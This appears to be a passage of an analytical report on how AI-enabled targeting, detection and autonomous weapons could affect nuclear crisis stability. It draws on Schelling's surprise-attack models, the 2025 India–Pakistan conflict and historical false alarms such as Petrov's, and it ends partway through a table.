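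Horowitz raises the opposite possibility, that an algorithm could recognise a launch sooner and so "buy back time" for the leader. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning, and suggests that a few more minutes could let a leader deliberate more. He also takes seriously Johnson's worry that a government might adopt launch on warning, or authorise local commanders in advance to fire, if it fears losing a fast conventional war before it can make a considered nuclear decision. But he notes that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat.

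Horowitz and Johnson are partly discussing different delays. Earlier detection lets a leader hear of events sooner, while AI on the battlefield can increase the number of events she hears about and make them follow one another faster. Both could happen in the same crisis.

Horowitz's argument holds if sensing and assessment take up a large part of the flight time, the software is reliable enough that officers don't spend the saved minutes rechecking it, and headquarters gives those minutes to the leader instead of launching sooner. Blair's figures suggest the United States would gain no more than four minutes. Johnson is right if the other side shortens its missiles' flight time by more than the software saves, or if commanders use faster information to act faster. His argument is also stronger where leaders feel compelled to launch on warning, because every minute cut from the flight time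 leaves them less time to think. A few minutes matter much less if leaders are prepared to wait.

Johnson and Horowitz agree that governments unsure of their second-strike capability are the most likely to take risks with automation. Johnson expects such states, including North Korea and perhaps China, to be more inclined to automate their nuclear forces, while Horowitz expects confident states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. Doubts about second-strike capability can also make striking first more tempting. The governments most likely to treat a missile's flight time as a deadline therefore have the strongest reason to let software speed up their response.

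### Review time for each target

In a bombing campaign, the attacker sets most of its own deadlines. A missile launcher that is about to drive away has to be hit soon, but a warehouse will still be there tomorrow. The time for checking each target therefore depends mainly on workload and staff:

review time per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 minutes ÷ targets per day

In another invented example, a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty round the clock, which provides 14,400 minutes of review time a day. With 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 14.4 minutes. If software proposes 5,000 a day and the staff stays the same, each gets about 2.9 minutes. To restore 14.4 minutes per target, the headquarters would need 50 reviewers on duty at all times, or 150 people working eight-hour shifts.

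This may be too pessimistic, because software can also take over part of the review. Suppose an officer used to spend eight of the 14.4 minutes finding photographs and old reports, and the other 6.4 judging the target. If software now fetches everything at once, he can spend all 14.4 minutes on judgement as long as the list stays at 1,000 targets. The list could grow to 2,250 before his time for judgement fell back to 6.4 minutes. With 5,000 targets, he would have much less time to judge each one than he did before. Whether he would notice a mistake in the time he has depends on how closely he examines the machine's proposal.

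A commander can use faster software to check each target more carefully, to hit more targets or to employ fewer people. The US Army's exercises with Maven suggest that commanders could need far fewer staff. It is not publicly known how much, if any, of the time AI saved in the Iran war went into extra checking.

### Four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought a brief war in May 2025 in which both sides used drones and India, by its own account, used AI extensively. It began after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) records that India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role, and that Indian forces struck what they called terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan on 7 May. India's Press Information Bureau says the opening air mission took 23 minutes, but India's leaders had up to 15 days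 after the Pahalgam attack to decide on it.

According to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases in 15 places on the night of 7 May. The next day, India used drones to attack Pakistani radars, and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at 36 locations. India hit air bases inside Pakistan early on 10 May, and a ceasefire took effect at five that afternoon. NDTV's *Timeline Of India-Pak 100-Hour Missile, Drone War Over Pahalgam Terror Attack* (2025) puts the length of the fighting at a little less than 100 hours.

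*How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* points out that the 2001–2002 standoff between India and Pakistan unfolded over months. Their recent crisis moved faster, probably in large part because missiles and drones let a government hit a distant base without first moving an army to the border. CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?* describes the recent fighting as the first aerial battle between the two states to involve drones. Even so, outsiders had time to intervene. The Trump administration held talks with both governments through the last night, and BASIC writes of the two countries "outsourcing escalation control to third parties".

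The best evidence on AI comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems at the time. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he said the army used around 23 applications to build a common picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI combined data from many sensors, assessed threats and reviewed events from the previous three hours. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that commanders saw feeds from drones, radars and satellites on one screen.

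ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports his claim that AI shortened the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, while a human stayed in the loop. None of these accounts gives the number of minutes saved. They describe the army's targeting and situation reports, and do not show that software hurried the political leaders who decided whether to escalate. A summary of the past three hours is also more useful to a headquarters that plans by the hour than to one with seconds to respond.

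Afzal (2026), in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia*, makes the stronger claim that in at least one phase of the crisis, rapid detection triggered faster alerts and left less time between observing an event and responding to it. She adds that political control remained intact. She does not identify the phase or give a source for the claim, and it is hard to check independently because the crisis produced what the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls "unprecedented levels of mis- and disinformation".

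Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile heading for the Nur Khan air base might carry a nuclear warhead, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. He did not explain where the figure came from. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives a BrahMos two to five minutes to reach Pakistani territory from northern or central India. The missile covers roughly a kilometre a second, so Sanaullah's figure would fit if radar crews first detected it about 30 to 50 kilometres from the base. India's attacks on radars may have delayed detection, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

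Software that detected the missile a minute earlier would have more than doubled the warning time. The crews still could not have told whether the warhead was nuclear, because a nuclear and a conventional BrahMos would look the same on radar. Pakistan's leaders could find out by waiting less than a minute for it to land. Waiting would have been much harder if they had believed the missile could destroy their means of retaliation. The warhead was conventional, and Pakistan replied with conventional weapons.

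## Why could faster, AI-guided forces make a first strike more tempting?

Two governments that both want peace can still go to war because each fears that the other will strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether these fears could reinforce each other until one side attacked. The book version, Schelling (1980), begins with an armed man who meets an armed burglar in his house. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the man is about to shoot, or that the man expects him to shoot, and fire first in what he regards as self-defence.

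Fast, AI-guided weapons make a first strike more tempting if they increase the advantage of going first. They may already do so for conventional forces. Disarming a nuclear power is far harder, and nobody has shown that AI makes it possible, but a government might act on the belief that it does.

### When a first strike pays

Suppose that peace costs a government nothing, that striking first costs it *a*, and that waiting costs it *b* if the other side attacks. A government that strikes pays *a* whatever the other side was planning. One that waits pays *b* only if an attack comes, so if it puts the chance of an attack at *p*, waiting costs *p* × *b* on average. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

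p > a/b

With *b* at 100 and *a* at 60, a first strike would make sense only if the government thought an attack more than 60 per cent likely. New weapons might cut *a* to 20 by enabling a first strike to destroy most of what the enemy could fire back. The threshold would then fall to 20 per cent, so a suspicion that was once too weak to justify a strike could now be strong enough, even though neither side had become more aggressive.

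Schelling's own formula gives the same answer by comparing how bad two mistakes would be. With *a* at 60, attacking an enemy who had no plans to attack is 60 worse than peace. Waiting for an enemy who does attack is 40 worse than striking first. The government should therefore strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60 percent.

The formula leaves out options besides striking or waiting, such as moving aircraft or calling the other capital. It also makes a fall in *a* from 60 to 20 look easier than it would be for nuclear powers. One surviving missile could destroy a city, so *a* stays very high unless the first strike destroys almost everything.

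### Fear on both sides

Schelling wanted to know whether a small temptation to strike first on each side could grow through rounds of "he thinks we think he'll attack". He gave each government a fixed chance of attacking through irrationality or by accident, and assumed both knew both figures. In his example, a government that calculates correctly should strike once the other's chance of such an attack passes 50 per cent. If both chances are 20 per cent, both governments should wait. If one is 80 per cent and the other 20, the government with the 20 per cent chance should attack in self-defence, and the other, foreseeing this, should attack too.

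He was surprised to find that fear either led both sides to war or added nothing to the risk they started with, with no gradual build-up in between.

Fear builds gradually when people react to it by becoming jumpier. A man who sees that a burglar is nervous becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the burglar further. Schelling thought warning systems could have the same effect even if everyone stayed calm. Officers watching for an attack can miss a plane or mistake a seagull for one. A worried government can tell them to demand less evidence before they respond, so that they miss fewer attacks but treat more seagulls as planes. The other side is then in greater danger of being attacked by mistake, and may demand less evidence in turn.

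To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side's estimate of the chance of an attack equals 0.1 plus 0.6 times the other side's estimate. The 0.1 is the suspicion each would have anyway, and the 0.6 is how strongly it reacts to the other's fear. If both start at 10 per cent, their estimates rise to 16, then 19.6, then 21.8, and eventually settle at 25 per cent, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

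An estimate of 25 per cent is below the threshold of 60 per cent for the old weapons but above the threshold of 20 per cent for the new ones. The two governments would be frightened but stay at peace with the old weapons, while the new ones would give each a reason to strike.

Small changes can reverse this result. If a telephone call or an inspection lowers the basic suspicion from 0.1 to 0.07, the estimates settle at 17.5 per cent and both sides wait, even with the new weapons. If suspicion stays at 0.1 but each side reacts more strongly, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the estimates settle at 50 per cent. Nobody has measured such figures for real governments.

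### Fast defences and fast offences

Autonomous weapons can act faster than weapons that wait for a person, and they also leave people with less control. GovAI's introduction to a Horowitz talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, treats these as separate characteristics. They may have opposite effects on the temptation to strike. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz argued that speed could reward whoever strikes first, while uncertainty could put leaders off. Commanders cannot be sure that their own machines will work or how the enemy's are programmed to respond.

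This uncertainty raises *a*. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that his drones will perform as they did in trials and a 30 per cent chance that they will fail and leave him facing an intact enemy. If *a* is 20 in the first case and 90 in the second, it averages 41, so his threshold is 41 per cent instead of 20. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's similar point that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat.

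Speed also has different effects depending on which weapons have it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Change | a | b | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new weapons | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Fast defences protect the government's own bases from surprise attack | 60 | 75 | 80% |
| The same defences can also stop most of the enemy's retaliation | 30 | 75 | 40% |
| The government gets a fast offence that destroys more before the enemy can reply | 20 | 100 | 20% |
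| The enemy gets the fast offence instead | 60 | 120 | 50% |

A close-in gun on a frigate protects only the ship, so it mostly reduces the damage from a surprise attack and makes waiting safer. A missile shield over a whole country does this too, but it could also shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived the country's own first strike, which makes striking first more tempting. Much the same software could run both. Even a cautious government's threshold for striking first can fall because of what its rival buys.

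CSIS attributes the tenfold rise in first-day targets in the Iran war to Maven, which is some evidence that targeting software strengthens the offence. The more an attacker can destroy on the first day, the less the victim has left to retaliate with. But that war was very one-sided, and it is hard to know how much of the effect would remain against an enemy with comparable forces.

Jacquelyn Schneider, as summarised by Grauer, argues that armed forces' dependence on a central information network can also give both sides a reason to act early. If an enemy can disable the network, the enemy gains by attacking it early, and the owner gains by using it before losing it. Forces that spread their information over many separate systems are in less danger, because no single attack would cripple them.

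Other work that Grauer reviews casts doubt on any simple rule. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled a build-up of cyber weapons and found that it helps attackers at first and defenders later. Drone swarms might follow the same pattern, while more precision-guided missiles would mainly help attackers. Caitlin Talmadge studied how wars might have escalated during the Cold War and found that new technology by itself rarely gave leaders a reason to escalate. More often, it sped up escalation that political and military aims were already driving.

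### Swarms

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are more worried than Horowitz. The two authors belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. They expect swarms of small drones to encourage surprise attacks because the attacker risks no pilots, the drones are cheap, and defenders struggle against many of them coming from all directions at once. They concede that none of these features is radically new by itself and that cheap weapons are not necessarily more likely to be used, but they worry about the combination.

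Their example is Perdix, a set of 103 tiny drones that the Pentagon demonstrated in October 2016. Fighter jets have released such drones at more than half the speed of sound. Each could carry a few hundred grams at most, which is useless against a concrete silo but might be enough to break an antenna, a sensor or an air intake, or to kill a leader.

There are two different dangers here. Cheap drones and the absence of pilots lower *a* whether or not a government fears an attack, so they could encourage it to start a war it wanted anyway. If *a* fell below zero, the government would expect to be better off after striking than at peace, so it would have reason to strike even if it didn't suspect an attack. The ability to overwhelm a defence matters more for pre-emption, because it also raises *b* for the other side, making it riskier for that side to wait.

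Recent wars have only partly tested the argument. By the American count, defenders stopped thousands of attack drones in the Iran war, so large numbers do not guarantee success. A coordinated swarm might do better than drones arriving separately. India's drone attacks on Pakistani radars in May 2025 came close to what Altmann and Sauer feared, but Pakistan's reply was conventional. That is only one case, and the attacks were far from destroying Pakistan's ability to retaliate.

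### Destroying fifty launchers

Horowitz explains how AI could threaten the trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Drones would watch large areas for long periods, and software would combine their pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to follow each truck almost continuously. Conventional missiles or bombs could then destroy the trucks.

Each attack in a disarming strike has to be almost certain to succeed. If an enemy has 50 launchers and each attack has the same, independent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is the chance of destroying one raised to the 50th power.

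| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.5 |

If an attacker's chance of destroying each target rises from 90 to 99 per cent, its chance of destroying them all becomes more than a hundred times as high. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance against each one.

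Even 90 per cent is hard to reach, because several steps must all succeed. If software finds a launcher 98 per cent of the time, the launcher is still there when the weapon arrives 95 per cent of the time, and the weapon works 97 per cent of the time, the overall chance of success is 90 per cent. AI could improve the first two figures but would do little to make the weapon itself more reliable.

In practice, failures would often share a cause. A planner might send two weapons at each launcher, hoping to raise the chance of destroying it from 90 per cent to 99. The second weapon helps if misses have unrelated causes, such as an engine fault in one weapon. But if the software has mistaken a decoy for a launcher, both weapons will hit the decoy. And if a new kind of camouflage net hides one launcher from the software, it will probably hide every other launcher under the same kind of net.

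Shared failures can also favour the attacker. Suppose that on 95 days out of 100 the tracking software works perfectly and the strike destroys every launcher. On the other five, the enemy has jammed or fooled the software, and the strike destroys nothing. Each launcher still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all 50 is now 95 per cent instead of 7.7 per cent. The attacker also has a 5 per cent chance of facing all 50. Most leaders would refuse that gamble in peacetime, but one who was sure that an attack was coming anyway might take it.

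Countermeasures more reliably favour the defender. Suppose the attacker surprises ten launchers, with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, but the other 40 crews hear of the attack and hide. If the chance of destroying each of those 40 launchers drops to 80 per cent, the chance of destroying all 50 falls to about one in 8,000.

The defender could also respond to better tracking by building more launchers. If it had 200, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* (1980) that thinking about surprise attack can reverse the usual conclusions about disarmament, because what matters is how many missiles would be left after the enemy's first strike. By this reasoning, deep cuts could make a crisis more dangerous if the remaining missiles were easy to find.

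### Old positions and large oceans

Horowitz mainly replies that launchers would move while the attacker sent their positions to weapons and the weapons travelled to them. After half an hour, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the attacker would have to search for every truck at once while the crews tried to hide.

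The Iran war gives this some support. American drones were hunting the launchers, yet defenders still had to intercept 1,500 ballistic missiles. This isn't a direct test, because the United States was not trying to disarm Iran in a single strike. But a nuclear-armed enemy would need to launch very few missiles.

Sensors could detect submarines at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and software could help pick out their sounds and decide where to search. Horowitz mentions an American naval research programme that tried to build ocean datasets and train software to track submarines better than people can.

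A detection at a narrow passage also goes out of date. A submarine travelling at only ten kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of open ocean a day later. Underwater drones following it would have to be quiet and last a long time at sea on small batteries, and they could not easily send messages through the water. Horowitz thinks the number of sensors needed would be huge even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages.

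These replies rest largely on limits set by distance, batteries and the physics of seawater, which ease more slowly than software improves. Horowitz acknowledges that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. An attacker also has to find 50 trucks to destroy a force of 50, but a country with only one submarine on patrol could lose its entire ability to retaliate from the sea if an attacker found and sank it.

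### Left of launch

"Left of launch" operations stop missiles before they take off, so they have to rely on a prediction that an attack is coming, whereas an ordinary interceptor responds to a missile already fired. A tool that could stop one imminent attack could also disable a whole force as part of a first strike.

Cyberattacks add a reason to act early. To have one ready, a government must get into the other side's systems in peacetime and keep its access secret. If a crisis prompts the other side to check its computers and repair the flaw that let the government in, the access is lost. A government relying on that access might therefore prefer to use it before this happens.

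A single flaw could also affect every missile that runs the same software. Exploiting it would again be a gamble, since the attack might disable an entire force or none of it, and the attacker could not test it beforehand without revealing it. AI could help find such flaws or predict launches, but almost everything about these operations is secret, and none is publicly known to have disabled a nuclear arsenal.

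If the defender's engineers find hostile code in one launcher during a crisis, they cannot quickly tell whether the other 49 are safe. The defender's leaders may then conclude that their missiles are less likely to work tomorrow than today.

### What leaders believe about their own vulnerability

No government can properly test a disarming strike. It can exercise against its own launchers, but it won't know all the tricks the enemy is saving for a war. A decision to strike would therefore rest on beliefs about how well the technology works, which Horowitz thinks will change as a technology matures. People tend to overrate it at first, may trust it too little after it disappoints them, and judge it more accurately with experience.

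Overrating tracking software would be especially dangerous because a small error in the estimated chance of destroying each launcher causes a large error in the estimated chance of destroying them all. A general who believes his forces have a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all 50. If the true figure for each launcher is 90 per cent, his chance of destroying all 50 is about one in 200.

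A state can also overestimate how vulnerable its nuclear forces are to a rival's first strike. Altmann and Sauer argue that the possibility of autonomous attacks on nuclear forces would increase distrust, even if the attacker had little confidence in a disarming strike. The rival would struggle to reassure the state, because proving that its software could not find the state's launchers would mean revealing how the software works.

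Machines could also shape these fears. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) mentions VRYAN, a computer program that the Soviet Union built to assess the risk of an American nuclear first strike. A modern version could give leaders a more accurate estimate of that risk, but it could also give them a false alarm that looked scientific.

Governments may also worry about future vulnerabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of thinking. A government that believed such AI would let a rival dominate it would have an incentive to attack before the rival finished building the AI. This would be a preventive war rather than a pre-emptive one, because the government would not think the rival was about to attack. The argument depends on leaders believing that the advantage would be decisive, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum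 question whether it would be.

### Launch on warning and authority given in advance

A government that thinks its missiles have become easier to find can hide them better or build more, but both take years. It can change its launch procedures much sooner, by planning to fire on warning or by authorising commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with their leaders. It could also automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union did to some extent with Perimeter.

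Under launch on warning, an attacker can no longer expect to destroy the missiles before they fly, so *a* rises and striking first becomes less attractive. But the attacker also has to worry that a false alarm will trigger a launch. In the earlier example with the new weapons, the threshold was 20 per cent and the estimates settled at 25. If both sides adopt launch on warning, *a* might rise from 20 to 40, which raises the threshold to 40 per cent. If fear of false alarms lifts the basic suspicion from 0.1 to 0.14, the estimates settle at 35 per cent and both sides wait. If suspicion rises to 0.18 instead, the estimates settle at 45 per cent and both sides strike.

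Better warning software could help by making radars less likely to miss a surprise attack and by producing fewer false alarms. But a frightened government could use the improvement to respond on less evidence, and Schelling noticed that some better warning systems would increase false alarms for this reason. He also found conditions in which two rivals would both be safer with no warning systems, provided that neither could gain more from a successful surprise attack than from peace. He doubted that rivals could enforce an agreement on how much evidence to require before responding, since neither can see how much the other's officers require. He suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's equipment.

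Pre-delegation, which means authorising commanders in advance to fire, protects against an attack on the leadership. Killing a president gains the attacker little if ten commanders can still fire. However, any of those ten might fire by mistake. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a severe crisis, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. The case for pre-delegation would be stronger if small drones could kill leaders, as Altmann and Sauer imagine, or if a conventional war moved too fast for leaders to keep up.

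Horowitz doubts that many governments would go this far, because leaders like to keep control over escalation and armed forces want reliable weapons. Dictators have another reason to refuse because they often distrust their own officers. But he suspects this distrust could also make them more willing to rely on algorithms, which cannot disobey an order or join a coup. A dictator who feared a surprise attack might therefore choose automation over pre-delegation.

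### Do confident states take fewer risks?

Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, because they have little to gain from a faster but less reliable system. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike might accept the lower reliability to gain speed.

The available evidence fits the thesis only loosely. The United States has submarines that are hard to find, and it has promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. It also decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said he liked having a "man in the loop" on such missions. Britain and France also rely on submarines and have made similar promises. Yet the United States has for decades kept the option of launching under attack, a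 risky procedure that confidence in its submarines has not removed.

Russia is harder to explain. Its very large arsenal, which includes submarines and mobile missiles, should make it one of the states more confident in their ability to retaliate. But it has pursued Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz argues that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it adds a second cause. If either conventional weakness or doubts about retaliation can account for risky behaviour, very few cases could prove the thesis wrong.

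China has had more reason than the United States to doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike, and the Pentagon thinks it is moving towards launch on warning. This supports the idea that insecure states choose faster procedures. But China has agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and public documents do not show it taking greater risks with AI than the United States. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate, but there is little public evidence of what either has done.

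Confidence will also be difficult to separate from other explanations. North Korea is both insecure and a dictatorship, and Horowitz expects each of these to encourage automation. Wealthy countries can afford both quiet submarines and careful testing, so their caution with AI may come from having good engineers. Nine nuclear-armed states are too few to separate these explanations.

The thesis is better at showing which governments might be tempted than who causes the danger. Horowitz himself notes that conventional uses of AI could put pressure on nuclear stability even if every state were careful with AI in its nuclear forces. A confident country could keep AI out of its own nuclear command and still push a weaker rival towards launch on warning by flying drones that might be able to find the rival's missiles.

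## How could a false alarm lead to a strike?

To lead to a nuclear strike, a false alarm would have to get past every check and reach a leader who was unwilling to wait and see whether any missiles landed. It would be much more dangerous in a crisis, when an attack already seemed likely. No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear strike. In the best-documented cases, officers checked the alarm against other sensors and rejected it within minutes.

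### How far an alarm can travel

After two false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts discussed a suspicious signal. If the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

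Some things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off heat much like a rocket engine's, so a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect many of them. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about signals that might have meant an attack. Four alarms in that period reached the second level, and no alarm had ever reached the third.

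William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the line for one of the four. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reports that one of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it was confident with four or five minutes left.

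### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The best-known early false alarm began on 5 October 1960, when a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. The radar sends out other pulses in that time, so a computer can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object much closer than it is.

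According to the documents behind the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated this radar alarm as false. The radar had not predicted any points of impact, as it should have done for real missiles. Popular accounts present the alarm as nearly the end of the world. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says NORAD went to its maximum alert.

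### A test on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live warning screens showed a simulated Soviet attack. Engineers were using the simulation software to test the computers, and nobody ever established exactly how its output reached the live screens. NORAD had earlier asked for funding for a separate test computer but had not received it.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not immediately tell that it was a test. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged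 the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his message was secret and Carter could have checked it.

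Another famous story linked to this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter, Gates wrote, when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the November one shortly before nine in the morning, so the June date fits the time of the call better.

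### Random twos, 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, one display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and then 200, and within two minutes bomber crews were on their way to start their engines.

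The officers soon doubted the display because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers jumped about in a way they would not in a real attack, and each command post saw different numbers. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data came by another route. This helped expose the error, but it also meant NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everybody knew there was no attack, but the conference widened the alert. Under standing procedures, it prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its flying command post for take-off, and the plane left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

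Soviet officers might have noticed such precautions and taken their own. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether this could start a chain reaction, an unnamed official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Engineers installed a software fix after 3 June. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June the false missile indications returned. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the fix did not immediately recognise the error, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD changed to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Budura (1980) records in *3/6 June False Indications* that NORAD also redesigned the test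 message, and that new rules required Strategic Air Command to wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning, or for data directly from the sensors. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected 46-cent chip fail again in tests.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, since people had judged the data correctly at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this gives the system too much credit. In his view, if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse, officials might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. Both views can be right, because Sagan was considering worse conditions than the ones the senators described.

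### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet officials already feared a surprise attack. In a 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). By 1983 he led the country.

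The false alarm came from how the Oko satellites looked for missiles. They viewed the American missile fields at a low angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night, sunlight reflected off high clouds into a satellite's sensor, and the computer reported five launches. Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He did not fully trust the new satellites and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the ground radars never confirmed the attack.

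Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although some popular versions of the story treat a launch as certain. A report of an attack would have gone to his superiors, then to the General Staff and finally to Andropov, while the radars continued to show nothing. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet procedures required more than a satellite alarm before a launch.

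Petrov's decision still mattered. He kept a false report of an attack from reaching frightened leaders who would have had only minutes to consider it. Nobody can know what they would have done, so we can say only that he stopped the false alarm before the other safeguards were tested.

### A research rocket, 1995

Sometimes sensors correctly detect a rocket, but its purpose is misjudged. In March 1980, the launch of Soviet submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during an exercise led to a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980) notes in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

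A similar false alarm reached the Russian president. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Its path looked to Russian radar crews like that of a missile from an American submarine. A single missile was a more plausible attack in this case than it had seemed to Petrov, because one warhead exploding high above Russia could have blinded the radars before a larger strike. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the radar crews never received the notice.

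The alarm activated the briefcase that links the president to the nuclear forces, and Boris Yeltsin consulted his military chiefs. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. No other publicly known false alarm has gone as far up the chain of command, but there is no good evidence that he was about to order a launch. The alarm happened because a letter was not passed on, not because the radar failed.

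### What is an alarm worth?

Petrov's doubts and the American officers' cross-checks have a mathematical basis. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. That sounds reliable, but the meaning of an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If that probability is *p*, then

chance of attack after an alarm = 0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.001 × (1 − p))

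On a quiet day, *p* might be one in a million. A million such days would bring about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is correct is only about 0.1 per cent. In a severe crisis, *p* might be one in 1,000. A million such days would bring 990 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the chance rises to about 50 per cent, even though the machine has not changed.

A second sensor can settle whether an alarm is false if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In the table, both sensors have the same error rates.

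| Evidence | Quiet day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
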